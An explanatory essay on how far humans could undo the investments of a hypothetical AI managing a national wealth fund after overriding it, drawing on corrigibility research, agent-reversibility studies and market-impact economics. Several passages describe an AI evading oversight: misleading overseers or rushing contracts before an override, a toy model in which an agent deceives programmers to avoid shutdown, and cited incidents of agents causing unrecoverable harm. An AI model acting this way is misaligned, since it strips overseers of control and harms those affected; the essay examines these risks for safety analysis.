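# How much of an AI fund manager's investing can be undone after humans override it

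## A public fund that owns most of the economy, and the AI that manages it

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that belongs to a state. Governments usually set one up to save a windfall, such as oil money, or to manage the country's reserves. The largest funds buy shares in so many companies that they become universal owners, meaning investors that own a slice of nearly the whole economy. This changes what counts as a good investment. An ordinary shareholder in a chemical company can profit when the company dumps its waste in a river. A universal owner probably also holds shares in the water utility and the food producer downstream, so it bears part of the damage through lower returns on those shares.

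Today's universal owners hold small stakes in many companies. A public fund could instead own most of a single country's productive capital, meaning its factories, power lines, machines and commercial buildings, and the firms that run them, with an AI system deciding where the fund's money goes. Nobody has built a fund like this. If somebody did, the obvious safeguard would be to let humans overrule the AI, but even with full power to do so, they might be unable to undo its earlier purchases, construction and contracts. How much they could undo would depend partly on the AI, but at least as much on who would buy the shares, what else a half-built factory could be used for, and what it costs to break a contract.

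### The largest fund that exists

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil and gas revenue, gives a sense of scale. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or more than $2 trillion, on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, runs the fund. According to *The fund* (2017), a web page that the manager keeps up to date, the fund owns shares in about 7,100 companies and on average holds 1.5 percent of all listed companies, which makes it the largest single investor in the world. Its biggest holding, in the chip designer Nvidia, was worth 612 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, less than 3 percent of the fund.

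Other investors also hold and trade nearly everything the fund owns. According to *The investments*, Norges Bank Investment Management's accounts for the first half of 2026, the fund is 72.1 percent shares, 25.8 percent bonds, 1.6 percent buildings owned outside the stock market, and 0.5 percent renewable energy projects. The fund invests only abroad so that the oil money does not overheat Norway's economy.

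A fund that held most of one country's capital would have few outside buyers. When the Norwegian fund wants to leave a company, it typically has a stake of one or two percent to sell, and the investors who hold the rest are potential buyers. *Strategy 28*, Norges Bank Investment Management's plan for 2026 to 2028, explains that the fund still trades patiently to limit how far its own orders move the price. A fund with 60 percent of a country's capital could sell only to the people who hold the other 40 percent and to whatever foreign investors the law lets in.

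The fund would also control the firms it owned, because a shareholder with 60 percent of a company can usually choose its board. A shareholder with 1.5 percent can vote and argue, but the company remains free to disagree. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings and held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026.

Controlling firms makes some of the fund's decisions easier to correct, because a board that the fund appointed will probably stop a project when the fund asks. But control also gives the fund's decisions much more effect on the physical economy. If Norway's fund buys Nvidia shares from another investor, the shares change owners and Nvidia carries on as before. If a majority owner decides that the country needs more of some industry, the firms it controls start building new facilities.

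### Buying, building and promising

A manager with this much capital puts money into an industry in three ways, which differ greatly in what they leave behind.

The fund can buy existing shares. The purchase pays the previous shareholders and changes who owns the company, but it gives the company no money and adds no new machines.

Paying for new plant is harder to undo. The fund spends the money on wages, steel and equipment, and gets a facility in a particular place that does a particular job. If the fund changes its mind, it can only find a buyer who wants the facility or another use for it.

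A fund can also make promises, such as guaranteeing to buy a supplier's output or committing to finance a project over several years. Little or no cash may move on the day of signing, but the supplier hires, borrows and builds because of the promise, and the fund gives up some of its freedom over how to spend future money.

Norway's fund does all of this, though it builds and promises little. It has bought into offshore wind projects in the North Sea and a German electricity grid. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026), told parliament in May, in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, that 0.4 percent of the fund was in renewable energy infrastructure, and that projects to which it had already committed capital would raise the share to 1 percent by 2030. The difference is roughly 130 billion kroner at the fund's present size. In May most of that money was presumably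 still in shares and bonds, and looking at the fund's holdings would not have revealed that it was already committed.

### What AI does in large funds today

Large public funds already use AI heavily, mostly to assist the people who make the decisions. Tangen said that all 680 employees of the Norwegian fund use it every day and that more than half use coding tools and write code themselves. Staff estimate that AI has raised productivity by over 20 percent. Language models screen every company in the portfolio, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*, and RTÉ reported that they look for risks including links to forced labour and corruption.

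Singapore's state investors describe much the same division of labour. GIC, which manages the government's reserves, announced in 2025 that it was building a prototype of a "virtual investment committee member". Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking* (2025) reports that staff upload the papers on a proposed deal, and about an hour later the tool returns a summary of the main issues and sample questions to ask. No one has reported that the tool has a vote. A year later, GIC was encouraging employees to treat AI as a "thought partner", and its board and investment committees still consisted of people, according to its *Report on the Management of the Government’s Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* (2026). Temasek, the other big Singaporean state investor, also uses AI to challenge its staff's assumptions and leaves the judgment to them, according to Marketing-Interactive's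 *Temasek bets on human-AI collaboration to transform investment decisions*.

Automation has gone furthest in trading. The Norwegian fund handles 49 million transactions a year, and Norges Bank Investment Management puts the automated share at 98 percent. A lot of that must be ordinary software, but Tangen credited AI with a significant share of a 30 percent cut in trading costs between 2023 and 2025, worth 4.8 billion kroner. Carrying out a trade cheaply is a different job from choosing what to own, though, and the manager writes in its strategy document, "Technology will augment our judgment, not replace it."

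That may loosen. Stian Kirkeberg, who heads the Norwegian fund's AI work, expects that some AI agents will eventually make limited decisions while staff monitor them. The fund does not allow this yet because the tools still make errors, according to the Reuters interviews in Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). Tangen said in the same article that some other investment firms have already automated their investment decisions, and that a long-term investor feels less pressure to follow them. At the end of 2026, no large public fund has handed the allocation of its capital to an AI system, and none has done so with most of a country's capital.

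### Overrides and corrigibility

A public fund is managed through a chain of delegation. In Norway, parliament sets the law, the Ministry of Finance writes the mandate, and the central bank's executive board delegates the daily work to Norges Bank Investment Management. Those higher up can change the instructions of those below. For example, temporary ethical guidelines from the ministry currently stop the bank from deciding to exclude companies.

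Here, the fund delegates its investment decisions to an AI system at the bottom of such a chain, called the AI manager. The overseers are the humans with legal authority to overrule it. An override is an order from the overseers that stops or replaces the AI manager's decisions. It might be as narrow as cancelling one purchase or as broad as switching the system off and giving the portfolio back to human staff.

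AI safety research has paid a lot of attention to whether an AI would go along with such an order. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. It can't be taken for granted, because a system that pursues a goal will, on the face of it, do worse at that goal if somebody switches it off or redirects it. This gives the system a reason to prevent the interruption. An AI manager could do so quietly in many ways, such as describing its positions misleadingly or hurrying to sign contracts before an expected order arrived. Researchers have tried to state formally what accepting correction requires, and their accounts matter for what "undoing" means.

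Even a perfectly corrigible AI manager may leave behind allocations that nobody can undo. Suppose it stops buying within a second of the override, opens its books, and helps its replacement in every way it can. The override changes every later decision, but the fund still owns the shares, the plant is still standing on its site, and the suppliers still have their signed guarantees.

Correctability is the degree to which overseers can still reach the outcomes they want after an override. It depends on the whole situation, including the markets, the machines and contract law, whereas corrigibility is a trait of the AI. Either can be high while the other is low. An obedient AI manager could spend three years investing in dams and leave its overseers very little room to change course. A defiant one that had held only short-term government bonds might be very hard to switch off but leave almost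 nothing to repair.

These problems don't seem unique to AI, since human fund managers and ministers also leave behind factories that nobody wants. An AI manager might commit money faster than people can review its decisions, and a single system might make the same mistake across a whole economy, but the losses would be of a familiar kind. Human cases can therefore provide evidence. Economists have studied for decades how much value survives when owners sell in a hurry or abandon a project, and large public owners run by humans have tried to reverse course before.

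### An invented example

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. All amounts are in billions of the country's currency.

A public fund owns 60 percent of the national capital stock (1,000 out of 1,667), and private holders own the remaining 667. An AI manager makes the fund's investment decisions, and overseers have the legal power to override it at any time.

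Over three years the AI manager puts 30 a year into one industry. That is 3 percent of the fund annually, large enough to notice and small enough that nobody feels obliged to stop it. By the end of year three the overseers have come to think that the whole push was a mistake, and they issue an override. The AI manager obeys immediately and commits nothing more to the industry. By then it has committed 90:

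| Part of the 90 | Amount | Who is on the other side | What exists when the override comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 40 | Private holders who sold them | Shares in the fund's portfolio; the sellers have the cash |
| New plant | 35 | Builders and equipment makers, working for firms the fund controls | Physical plant that suits this industry |
| Purchase guarantees | 15 | Private suppliers | Contracts that bind the fund to buy |

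A purchase guarantee here is a promise to buy a supplier's output on terms fixed in advance. The table lists each guarantee at the full amount promised, whether or not the fund has paid anything yet.

The overseers might be wrong about the industry. Perhaps the AI manager saw something they missed, and in ten years everyone will regret the override. Overseers, like any owner, will sometimes judge poorly. The example does not settle whether they are right, because the question is what their order can accomplish once they have given it.

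How the 90 is split matters more than the total. The Norwegian fund's experience of buying and selling is a reasonable starting point for only the 40 in existing shares. The other 50 is in plant and promises, where the Norwegian fund has so far kept only a very small part of its money. If all 90 had gone into existing shares, this fund would look like a bigger and clumsier version of Norway's.

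## What it means to undo an allocation

The overseers in the invented example want to undo three years of investment in one industry. That could mean any of four things, and an override can fully achieve one while making no progress on another.

The humans might only want the AI manager to stop investing in the industry, in which case it buys no more shares, starts no new plants and signs no more guarantees. They might also want it to redirect the money, so that the 30 a year goes into housing instead. Both aims concern future investment, so an obedient AI manager can carry them out on the day of the order.

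Restoring the earlier state takes more work. The fund would have to get its old assets back, the private sellers would have to take back their shares, and someone would have to turn the site of the new plant back into a field.

The most ambitious aim is to catch up, meaning to reach the state the country would now be in if the mistake had never happened. This differs from restoration because three years have passed. Suppose the fund spent the 75 on shares and plant in three equal parts, one at the start of each year, and could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere. Without the mistake, that money would now have grown to 82.8. Returning the whole 75 would restore what the fund spent but still leave it 7.8 behind.

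Catching up also requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. The entry on *low impact* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes two AI systems that share a task, either of which would take over all of it if the other did nothing. Each compares the actual world with one in which it stays idle and concludes that it had almost no effect, though together they have a large one. Investments have the same problem. The AI manager's 35 changed little if private investors were about to build the same plant anyway, but a great deal if they weren't.

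Compensation differs from undoing an allocation because it pays people for a loss without reversing it. For example, a supplier that has closed can be compensated and still not reopen.

How much of an allocation humans can undo depends on what the AI manager did. In the table below, the fund moves money between two of its own accounts, buys shares, demolishes an old factory to clear a site, and stops ordering from a supplier, which then closes.

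| Action | Restoring the earlier state | Catching up | Compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | Send it back | Add any interest missed | Nobody else has lost anything |
| Buying shares | Possible if somebody buys them back at the old price | Also needs the returns the money would have earned elsewhere | The sellers already have their money, so any loss is the fund's own |
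| Demolishing a factory | Impossible, since a replica is a new factory | Also needs the missing years of output | Pay the owner and the workers |
| Withdrawing orders until a supplier closes | Someone can register the company again, but its staff and customers have moved on | Also needs the contracts and skills it would have gained since | Pay the former owners and staff |

The table has no columns for stopping and redirecting because both are available in every row and neither repairs anything. The supplier may be the hardest to restore, even though its building could still be standing. A company is partly a set of relationships between people, and those people have since found other jobs and other suppliers. Bringing the company back requires their agreement, which neither the AI manager nor the overseers can order.

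### Reversal cost and recoverable share

Most investments are partly reversible, and how much can be undone depends on how long the overseers can wait. A half-finished power station may fetch only its scrap value if the fund has to sell within a month, but with two years to look, the fund might find a buyer that wants to finish it.

Two quantities describe this. Let K be the amount the fund committed. Let R(t) be the value it can free for other uses within a time t after the override, once it has paid for selling, dismantling and any penalties. The recoverable share is the fraction of the commitment that can still go to another use:

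r(t) = R(t) / K

The reversal cost is the value lost in moving from the present allocation to the one the overseers want:

C(t) = K − R(t) = (1 − r(t)) × K

K is 35 for the new plant. If the fund could sell the plant for 7 within a month, the recoverable share would be 0.2 and the reversal cost would be 28. If two years of searching for a buyer raised the price to 14, the recoverable share would rise to 0.4 and the reversal cost would fall to 21. Any part of K that the fund could not recover however long it waited is a sunk cost.

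For a purchase guarantee, K is the amount promised. A fund that pays a supplier 5 to cancel a promise of 15 frees 10, so the recoverable share is two thirds. The share can be negative if, for example, cleaning up a contaminated site costs more than everything on it is worth, because the fund then loses more than it invested.

The formula attributes the whole shortfall to the reversal, including value lost before anyone gave the order. This is the right way to measure how much an override can recover. Overseers who are still deciding whether to give the order need instead to compare R with what the plant would be worth if they left it running.

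It also matters who bears the loss. If the fund sells shares worth 40 for 34, it loses 6, but the buyers gain 6 and the country still has all its factories. If the fund scraps a plant that cost 35 and recovers 14, the other 21 is lost to everyone. A public fund should probably worry more about the scrapped plant, although the cheap sale moves public wealth into private hands.

Some losses do not fit on this scale. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing about environmental harm, gave two reasons for calling a loss irreversible. One is that it closes off options. Somebody who builds now gives up the chance to decide later with more knowledge, and economists can put a monetary value on that chance. The other is that money cannot replace what is lost, as when a species dies out.

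Building a power station on an ordinary field mostly limits what the fund can do later. If the AI manager had instead flooded an inhabited valley for a reservoir, the people who lived there would have lost something that r doesn't measure, even if the fund compensated every household generously. Overseers would do better to list such losses alongside r than to invent a price for them.

### What corrigibility covers

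None of these quantities depends much on whether the AI manager obeys an override, which is what most corrigibility research has studied. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version that later work builds on. A corrigible agent must accept correction from its programmers, and ideally help with it, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. When it modifies itself or builds new systems, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

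In their formal model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal reward unless the programmers press the button, in which case it is rewarded for shutting down.

The right size for the shutdown reward is hard to choose. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. The agent could give up 1 of the 10 to mislead the programmers, which would cut the chance that they press the shutdown button from 50 percent to 10 percent. If it is honest, it gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average. If it misleads them, it gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it misleads them. With a shutdown reward of 30, it would gain by provoking a shutdown instead. With a reward of exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of this, but they found no scheme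 that met all of their requirements.

In the basic model, the shutdown reward depends only on whether the agent's last action is a shutdown. An AI manager that put 90 into industrial plant nobody wants would earn the same shutdown reward as one that kept the money in government bonds. Soares and colleagues recognized that the model was incomplete in this respect and noted that defining safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right.

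*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the same focus, calling a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that such obedience and good outcomes are logically independent. In a one-round model, an AI can satisfy the corrigibility requirements and leave people worse off on average, or violate them and leave people better off. Nayebi's design therefore scores caution about irreversible effects separately from deference. It ranks caution fourth of five, below deference, access to the off switch and truthfulness, but above doing the task well.

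### Conditions on what the AI leaves behind

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2020 that looks at outcomes. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on does not lower what people can attain for any goal in the set. In symbols, for every goal P in the set:

V<sub>P</sub>(on) ≥ V<sub>P</sub>(off)

Here V<sub>P</sub> is how well people can expect to do if P is their goal and they pursue it as best they can.

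Suppose the set contains three things the overseers might turn out to want: the new industry, more housing, and higher pensions. The obedient AI manager in the example helps with the industry, but it is still obstructive if its spending on industrial plant leaves the country able to build less housing than if nobody had switched the system on. An AI can also accept every correction and still be obstructive by acting faster than anyone can correct it.

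Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, connected Turner's idea to obedience. In their model an AI acts, and a human then either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it go on. S = 0 means that the AI and any systems it created have stopped. The human ends up with some utility U, on a scale where 0 is neutral. An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for a shutdown, it happens with certainty. The "do" extends this to situations in which the human would not in fact have asked.
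- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | I], then H = 0, where I is the information the human has. The human asks for a shutdown whenever stopping looks better than continuing. The AI has to ensure this, so it cannot escape shutdown through threats or deception.
- Caution: E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. If the AI stops, the human can expect to end up no worse than neutral.

Caution is the only one of the three conditions that concerns the state left behind after the AI stops; obedience and vigilance concern the order to stop. Carey and Everitt added caution because an AI that obeys perfectly can still make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ever tell it to stop. An AI manager would be in that position if it alone knew how to run the country's electricity grid.

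Carey and Everitt proved that an AI meeting all three conditions leaves the human no worse than neutral on average. They also proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, provided the human stays vigilant after a change of mind. But their version of non-obstruction has a different baseline from Turner's, and for a fund the difference is large. Turner compares using the AI with never having switched it on, whereas Carey and Everitt compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has already acted. By then the unwanted plant has been built in both cases, so the 35 cancels out.

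Caution does count the plant, but it is a weak guarantee. It averages over outcomes, so a 90 percent chance of ending up 10 above neutral makes up for a 10 percent chance of ending up 80 below. It also requires only that stopping be tolerable, so a rich country could lose all 90 and still be above neutral. And it depends on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that if anyone could write that function down, instructions would be largely unnecessary. They suggest penalizing large or irreversible effects as a rough substitute.

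*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a stricter idea, using the example of an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may carry on. In an abortable plan, the AI builds every machine to destroy itself on command, and starting the plan and then aborting it changes very little overall. For an AI fund manager, this means working out how to exit an investment before committing to it, which is much easier for a contract than for a dam.

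*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes reversibility part of corrigibility. Its ideal agent prefers actions that people can easily reverse or abort, and it asks for advice before irreversible ones. In one example, the agent finds a refrigerator door open and cannot tell whether somebody meant to leave it that way. It closes the door, because the owner can warm the food up later but cannot reverse spoilage, and then tells the owner.

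An AI manager that is unsure about an industry could hold bonds instead of funding a plant, since its overseers can build the plant later but cannot recover the steel and labour used to build one. But waiting can also be irreversible, because a supplier that needs an order this year may not exist next year.

### Sorting the actions of software agents

AI agents that edit files, send messages and spend money already raise these questions on a small scale. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that such agents can use into five classes:

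| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| Restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent's side can put back before any outsider sees the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
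| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 31 allow exact restoration and 115 allow no restoration. These labels are draft judgments. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter than the draft.

The tools also come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes where they could, and the result differed from their own classification for 118 of 481 tools. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable.

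Their experiments with real files are more informative than the labels. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the test software restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Another procedure removed only the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but it made no change when both had edited the same line. The user presumably wanted the file as it would have been without the agent's mistake, and restoring an earlier copy is a poor way to get that once other people have edited the file.

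*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the state of the world. Cutting text from the agent's working memory rolls its beliefs back completely, but the world can be rolled back only as far as the agent's past actions allow. If an action conflicts with a new instruction and has no exact inverse, somebody has to spend resources making up for it or live with it. Better planning by the agent can't change that. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the classes of action, but it still matters for the fund because a more capable AI manager that takes over after the override inherits the same plant and contracts.

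Zhai and colleagues also propose that an agent given a new instruction go back to the earliest costly action that conflicts with it and keep everything before that action. In tests on simulated tasks, this produced results about as good as starting over and wasted roughly one fifteenth as many steps. The fund's overseers could likewise keep whatever fits the new plan.

One of their measures, the fraction of a task's available tools that are harmless or exactly reversible, transfers less well to a fund. If nine of a fund's ten permitted kinds of investment were reversible, it would score 90% even if all the money went into the tenth. The recoverable share avoids this problem because it is based on the amount of money in each investment instead of the number of options.

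Failures outside the laboratory look similar. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases and found 42 in which the people affected had no effective repair. In one of the 42, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the stranger's place. The databases include only reported incidents, so these figures do not give a failure rate.

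Wang and colleagues also describe a telecoms company's bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not call back the people and equipment already on the move. They conclude that designers cannot add reversal afterwards, because whether an action can be reversed depends on what it left intact.

### No saved copy of an economy

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the person restoring it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A file on a private computer can meet all three. The 40 in existing shares is the easiest part of the fund's 90 to undo, yet it meets only the first. A share register lists who owned what, but the fund cannot make the sellers take their shares back, and they have had up to three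 years to spend the money.

Undoing the fund's effects on the whole economy would require records that don't exist, including records of what workers learned, which customers switched suppliers, and which projects private investors dropped when they saw the fund moving in. Even complete records would not help much, because returning everybody to their position of three years ago would wipe out whatever they had built since. The overseers can instead make new allocations from where the country now stands, and some of those will bring it closer to what they want.

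The size of a share purchase affects how well it can be undone, which is usually not true of deleting files. With a complete backup, restoring ten thousand deleted files takes longer than restoring ten but works equally well. An investor with a few thousand shares can sell them in an afternoon at close to the quoted price, but the fund has 40 billion to sell and few outside buyers, so getting out of the same kind of purchase may be expensive.

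## Selling shares when the seller owns most of the market

To sell the 40 in existing shares, the fund has to find buyers, and it will usually have to offer a lower price. Market impact is the price change that an investor's own buying or selling causes.

At any moment, some investors are ready to buy a company's shares just below the current price, and others would buy only at a much lower one. A small sale can be filled by the buyers offering the most, but a larger sale also has to go to buyers who offer progressively less. Some traders who notice the selling hold back, because they suspect that the seller knows something bad about the company or because they expect a lower price tomorrow. Large investors therefore split a sale into many small orders and spread them out, which gives new buyers time to arrive.

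### The square-root law

For sales of ordinary size, the price fall follows a surprisingly regular formula:

impact ≈ c × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the number of shares sold, V is the number traded on a normal day, σ is the daily volatility (how much the price typically moves in a day), and c is a constant close to 1. If a share typically moves 2 percent in a day and an investor sells a quarter of a day's volume, the price falls by about 2% × √0.25, or 1 percent. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall.

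The price falls with the square root of the amount sold if there are few buyers near the current price and steadily more further down. Suppose the number of shares people want at each price is proportional to its distance below the current price. To push the price down by x, the seller has to fill every order along the way, and those orders add up to an amount proportional to x². *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo that selling moves the price whether or not the seller knows something about the shares that buyers don't. If that is right, the overseers could not avoid the fall by announcing that they were selling only for policy reasons.

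The most thorough test also comes from Tokyo. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account's trading on the city's stock exchange from 2012 to 2019. They grouped each trader's consecutive orders in the same direction into one large order and measured how the price moved. Across 2,299 data sets, one for each actively traded stock in each half of the period, the exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The same procedure also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that obeyed the square root exactly, so the small gap seems to come from the estimation method.

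Sato and Kanazawa counted orders on different days as separate, so their result does not cover a sale that takes weeks, as the fund's would. If the whole capital stock of 1,667 is treated as traded shares, and the 667 in private hands changes hands once a year, about 2.7 trades each day. The 40 that the fund sells is then 15 days' volume. With a daily volatility of 1 percent and c equal to 1, the formula gives a price fall of about 4 percent.

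The formula becomes implausible when applied to the whole fund. Selling all 1,000 would take 375 days' trading volume, yet the formula gives a fall of only 19 percent. Private holders, whose shares are worth 667 altogether, would have to pay more than 800 in cash. Under a square-root law, each further share sold moves the price less than the last, which can't remain true when the seller is running out of buyers.

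### Where the buyers' cash comes from

Another approach starts with who could buy the 40 and what they would pay for it. Many shares belong to funds that must keep a roughly fixed mix of shares and bonds. Suppose a fund has 80 in shares and 20 in bonds, and must stay at 80 percent shares. It has no reason to buy more shares at today's price. If share prices fall by 10 percent, its shares are worth 72 and make up only 78 percent of its assets, so it spends 1.6 of its bonds on shares, which increases the number it holds by about 2 percent. Getting such funds to absorb an extra 2 percent therefore takes a price fall of about 10 percent.

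*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) proposes the inelastic markets hypothesis and tests it on American data. It estimates that moving one dollar from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about five dollars, with a range of three to eight. Moving a dollar out lowers it by the same amount. In the paper's simplest model the change is permanent, because somebody has to be willing to hold the extra shares for good. Selling slowly would then avoid the temporary part of the price fall but not the permanent part.

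If the fund sells its 40 for cash, it is selling 2.4 percent of the market. With a multiplier of 5, prices fall by about 12 percent. The fund gets roughly 37.6 because the price falls as it sells, and its remaining 960 loses about 115 in market value. That loss would be about 69 with a multiplier of 3 and about 184 with a multiplier of 8.

Even these figures are probably too low for this seller. Gabaix and Koijen weight each investor's willingness to buy by the share of the market it owns, and here the investor that owns 60 percent is the seller. The private holders would have to take on 6 percent more shares than they now own. If they respond as weakly to prices as the funds above, prices would fall by between 23 percent (following the 80 percent rule exactly) and 30 percent (extending the estimate in a straight line). Foreign buyers could reduce the fall if the law allows them to buy.

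The result is very different if the fund spends the proceeds on other shares. Private holders then need no extra cash, because they can sell those other shares to the fund and use the money to buy the ones it is selling. Gabaix and Koijen do not count such swaps as money leaving the market. The swaps do change the price of one industry relative to the rest. Recent studies of individual companies suggest that selling 1 percent of a company lowers its share price by about 1 percent.

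Suppose the industry's shares are worth 200 and the fund owns 120 of that. If the fund sells 40, it is selling a fifth of the industry, so the industry's share prices fall by about 20 percent and the fund receives about 36. When it spends the 36 on the other shares in the market, which are worth 1,467, their prices rise by about 2.5 percent.

| What the fund does with the 40 | Price change | What it receives | Change in value of the shares it already held and kept |
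|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for cash, multiplier of 5 | Whole market down 12% | 37.6 | −115 |
| Sells for cash, only private holders respond (straight-line estimate) | Whole market down 30% | 34 | −288 |
| Swaps into other industries | Industry down 20%, the rest up 2.5% | 36, in other shares | −16 on the industry, +22 on the rest |

A shortage of private buyers would make prices move more in the swap too, but the gains and losses would still largely offset each other. Overseers who want a different mix of shares are therefore much better off than those who want money for pensions.

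### How far to trust the multiplier

Most financial economists would have expected a far smaller number. *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022) reports that, in standard models, prices would rise by less than 1 percent if a sovereign wealth fund bought a tenth of the American stock market. In those models a share is worth its future dividends, so if prices drop while dividends stay the same, investors rush to buy the cheap shares. Gabaix and Koijen argue that few investors can do this on a large scale. Hedge funds own less than 5 percent of the market and tend to cut their holdings in bad times.

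The estimate depends on a new statistical method. Gabaix and Koijen take the trades of large institutions, remove whatever the institutions have in common, and treat the remainder as unrelated to news. If the remainder still reflects some shared news, the method attributes price changes caused by that news to the trades, and the multiplier comes out too high. Gabaix and Koijen stress that their idea "remains just that: a hypothesis".

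They also cite Hong Kong, whose government bought 6 percent of the local stock market in August 1998 to fight off speculators. Prices rose 24 percent more than expected and stayed up for at least eight weeks, which suggests a multiplier of about 4. But part of the rise may have come from buyers returning because they saw that the government was prepared to defend the market.

Vayanos (2020), in *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, traces the effect in the model to the restricted mandates of asset managers. A government can change some of those restrictions, so the state that owns the imagined fund could let pension schemes hold more shares before the sale, or open the market to foreigners. Either change would take time and have its own risks, but the overseers need not treat the multiplier as fixed.

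### Paper losses and lost factories

A loss of 115, nearly three times the amount the overseers wanted to move, would look terrible in the fund's accounts. But the factories still produce as much as before. If the fund never meant to sell its other 960, it goes on receiving the same dividends.

The fund's reversal cost, as defined earlier, is only the 2.4 it failed to recover on the 40, and even that goes to the buyers. The private holders also lose about 80, again on paper, on the shares they already owned.

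Paper losses can still do real damage. A fund that has borrowed against its shares may have to sell more of them when prices fall. Companies that issue shares to raise money get less for each one, so they may build less. Gabaix and Koijen describe the reverse effect for government purchases, which raise share prices and could encourage hiring and investment. If the law ties pensions or public spending to the fund's market value, a fall in share prices also cuts pensions or spending. Overseers could avoid some of this damage by valuing the fund on its income instead of its share prices, but that would also make a real loss easier to hide.

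### The Bank of Japan's long exit

Japan's central bank has come closer than most public owners to the fund's position. It owns exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of shares that track a market index and trade like a single share. It began buying them in 2010 and bought far more from 2013, to push up share prices and help the country escape deflation (河谷, 2025, *【1 分解説】日銀による ETF 売却とは？*). When the Bank stopped in March 2024, it had spent about 37 trillion yen.

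On 19 September 2025 the Bank of Japan's board voted unanimously to start selling its exchange-traded funds (ETFs). *Bank of Japan's ETF sell-off is a sideshow*, by the economist Mitchell, quotes the Bank's statement that one principle of the sale was to avoid destabilizing markets. The Bank would sell 330 billion yen a year at book value, the price it had originally paid. That was about 0.05 percent of all trading, according to Adnkronos' *BOJ Decides to Sell ETFs, J-REITs* (2025). At that pace the sale would take more than a century. Share prices fell on the news but soon recovered much of the loss, The Japan Times reported.

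The Bank based the pace on an earlier sale. Between 2002 and 2010 it had bought shares from struggling banks, and it sold them gradually from 2016 until July 2025, according to Kihara (2025) in *BOJ completes sale of stock holdings, market focus shifts to ETFs*. But that holding had cost only about 2 trillion yen at its peak. As 中村 (2025) points out in *日本銀行が ETF・J-REIT の市場売却を決定*, the Bank had also bought much of it at very low prices during a crisis, so selling carried little risk of a loss.

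The Bank of Japan began selling its ETFs in January 2026 and had reduced the holding by 5.3 billion yen at book value by the end of that month, according to Jiji Press' *BOJ Begins Unloading ETFs in Jan* (2026). Makoto Hamaguchi, an opposition party's policy chief, argued that faster sales could help pay for a cut in the tax on food. The Bank refused, according to Central Banking's *BoJ rejects opposition’s call for faster ETF selloff*. Its governor, Kazuo Ueda, had told lawmakers in December that the whole sale would take "a little over 100 years".

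On 30 October 2026, the Bank of Japan's board unanimously raised the pace of its ETF sales to about 860 billion yen a year at book value, starting in January 2027. That is about 2.46 trillion yen at market prices, or 0.1 percent of trading. At the new pace, selling the Bank's whole holding would take 43 years, compared with 112 at the old one, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan Raises ETF Sales Pace* (2026). The Bank may slow or pause the sales if markets deteriorate. Gehrke (2026), in *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding*, explains that trading on the Tokyo exchange had grown enough for the market to absorb faster sales.

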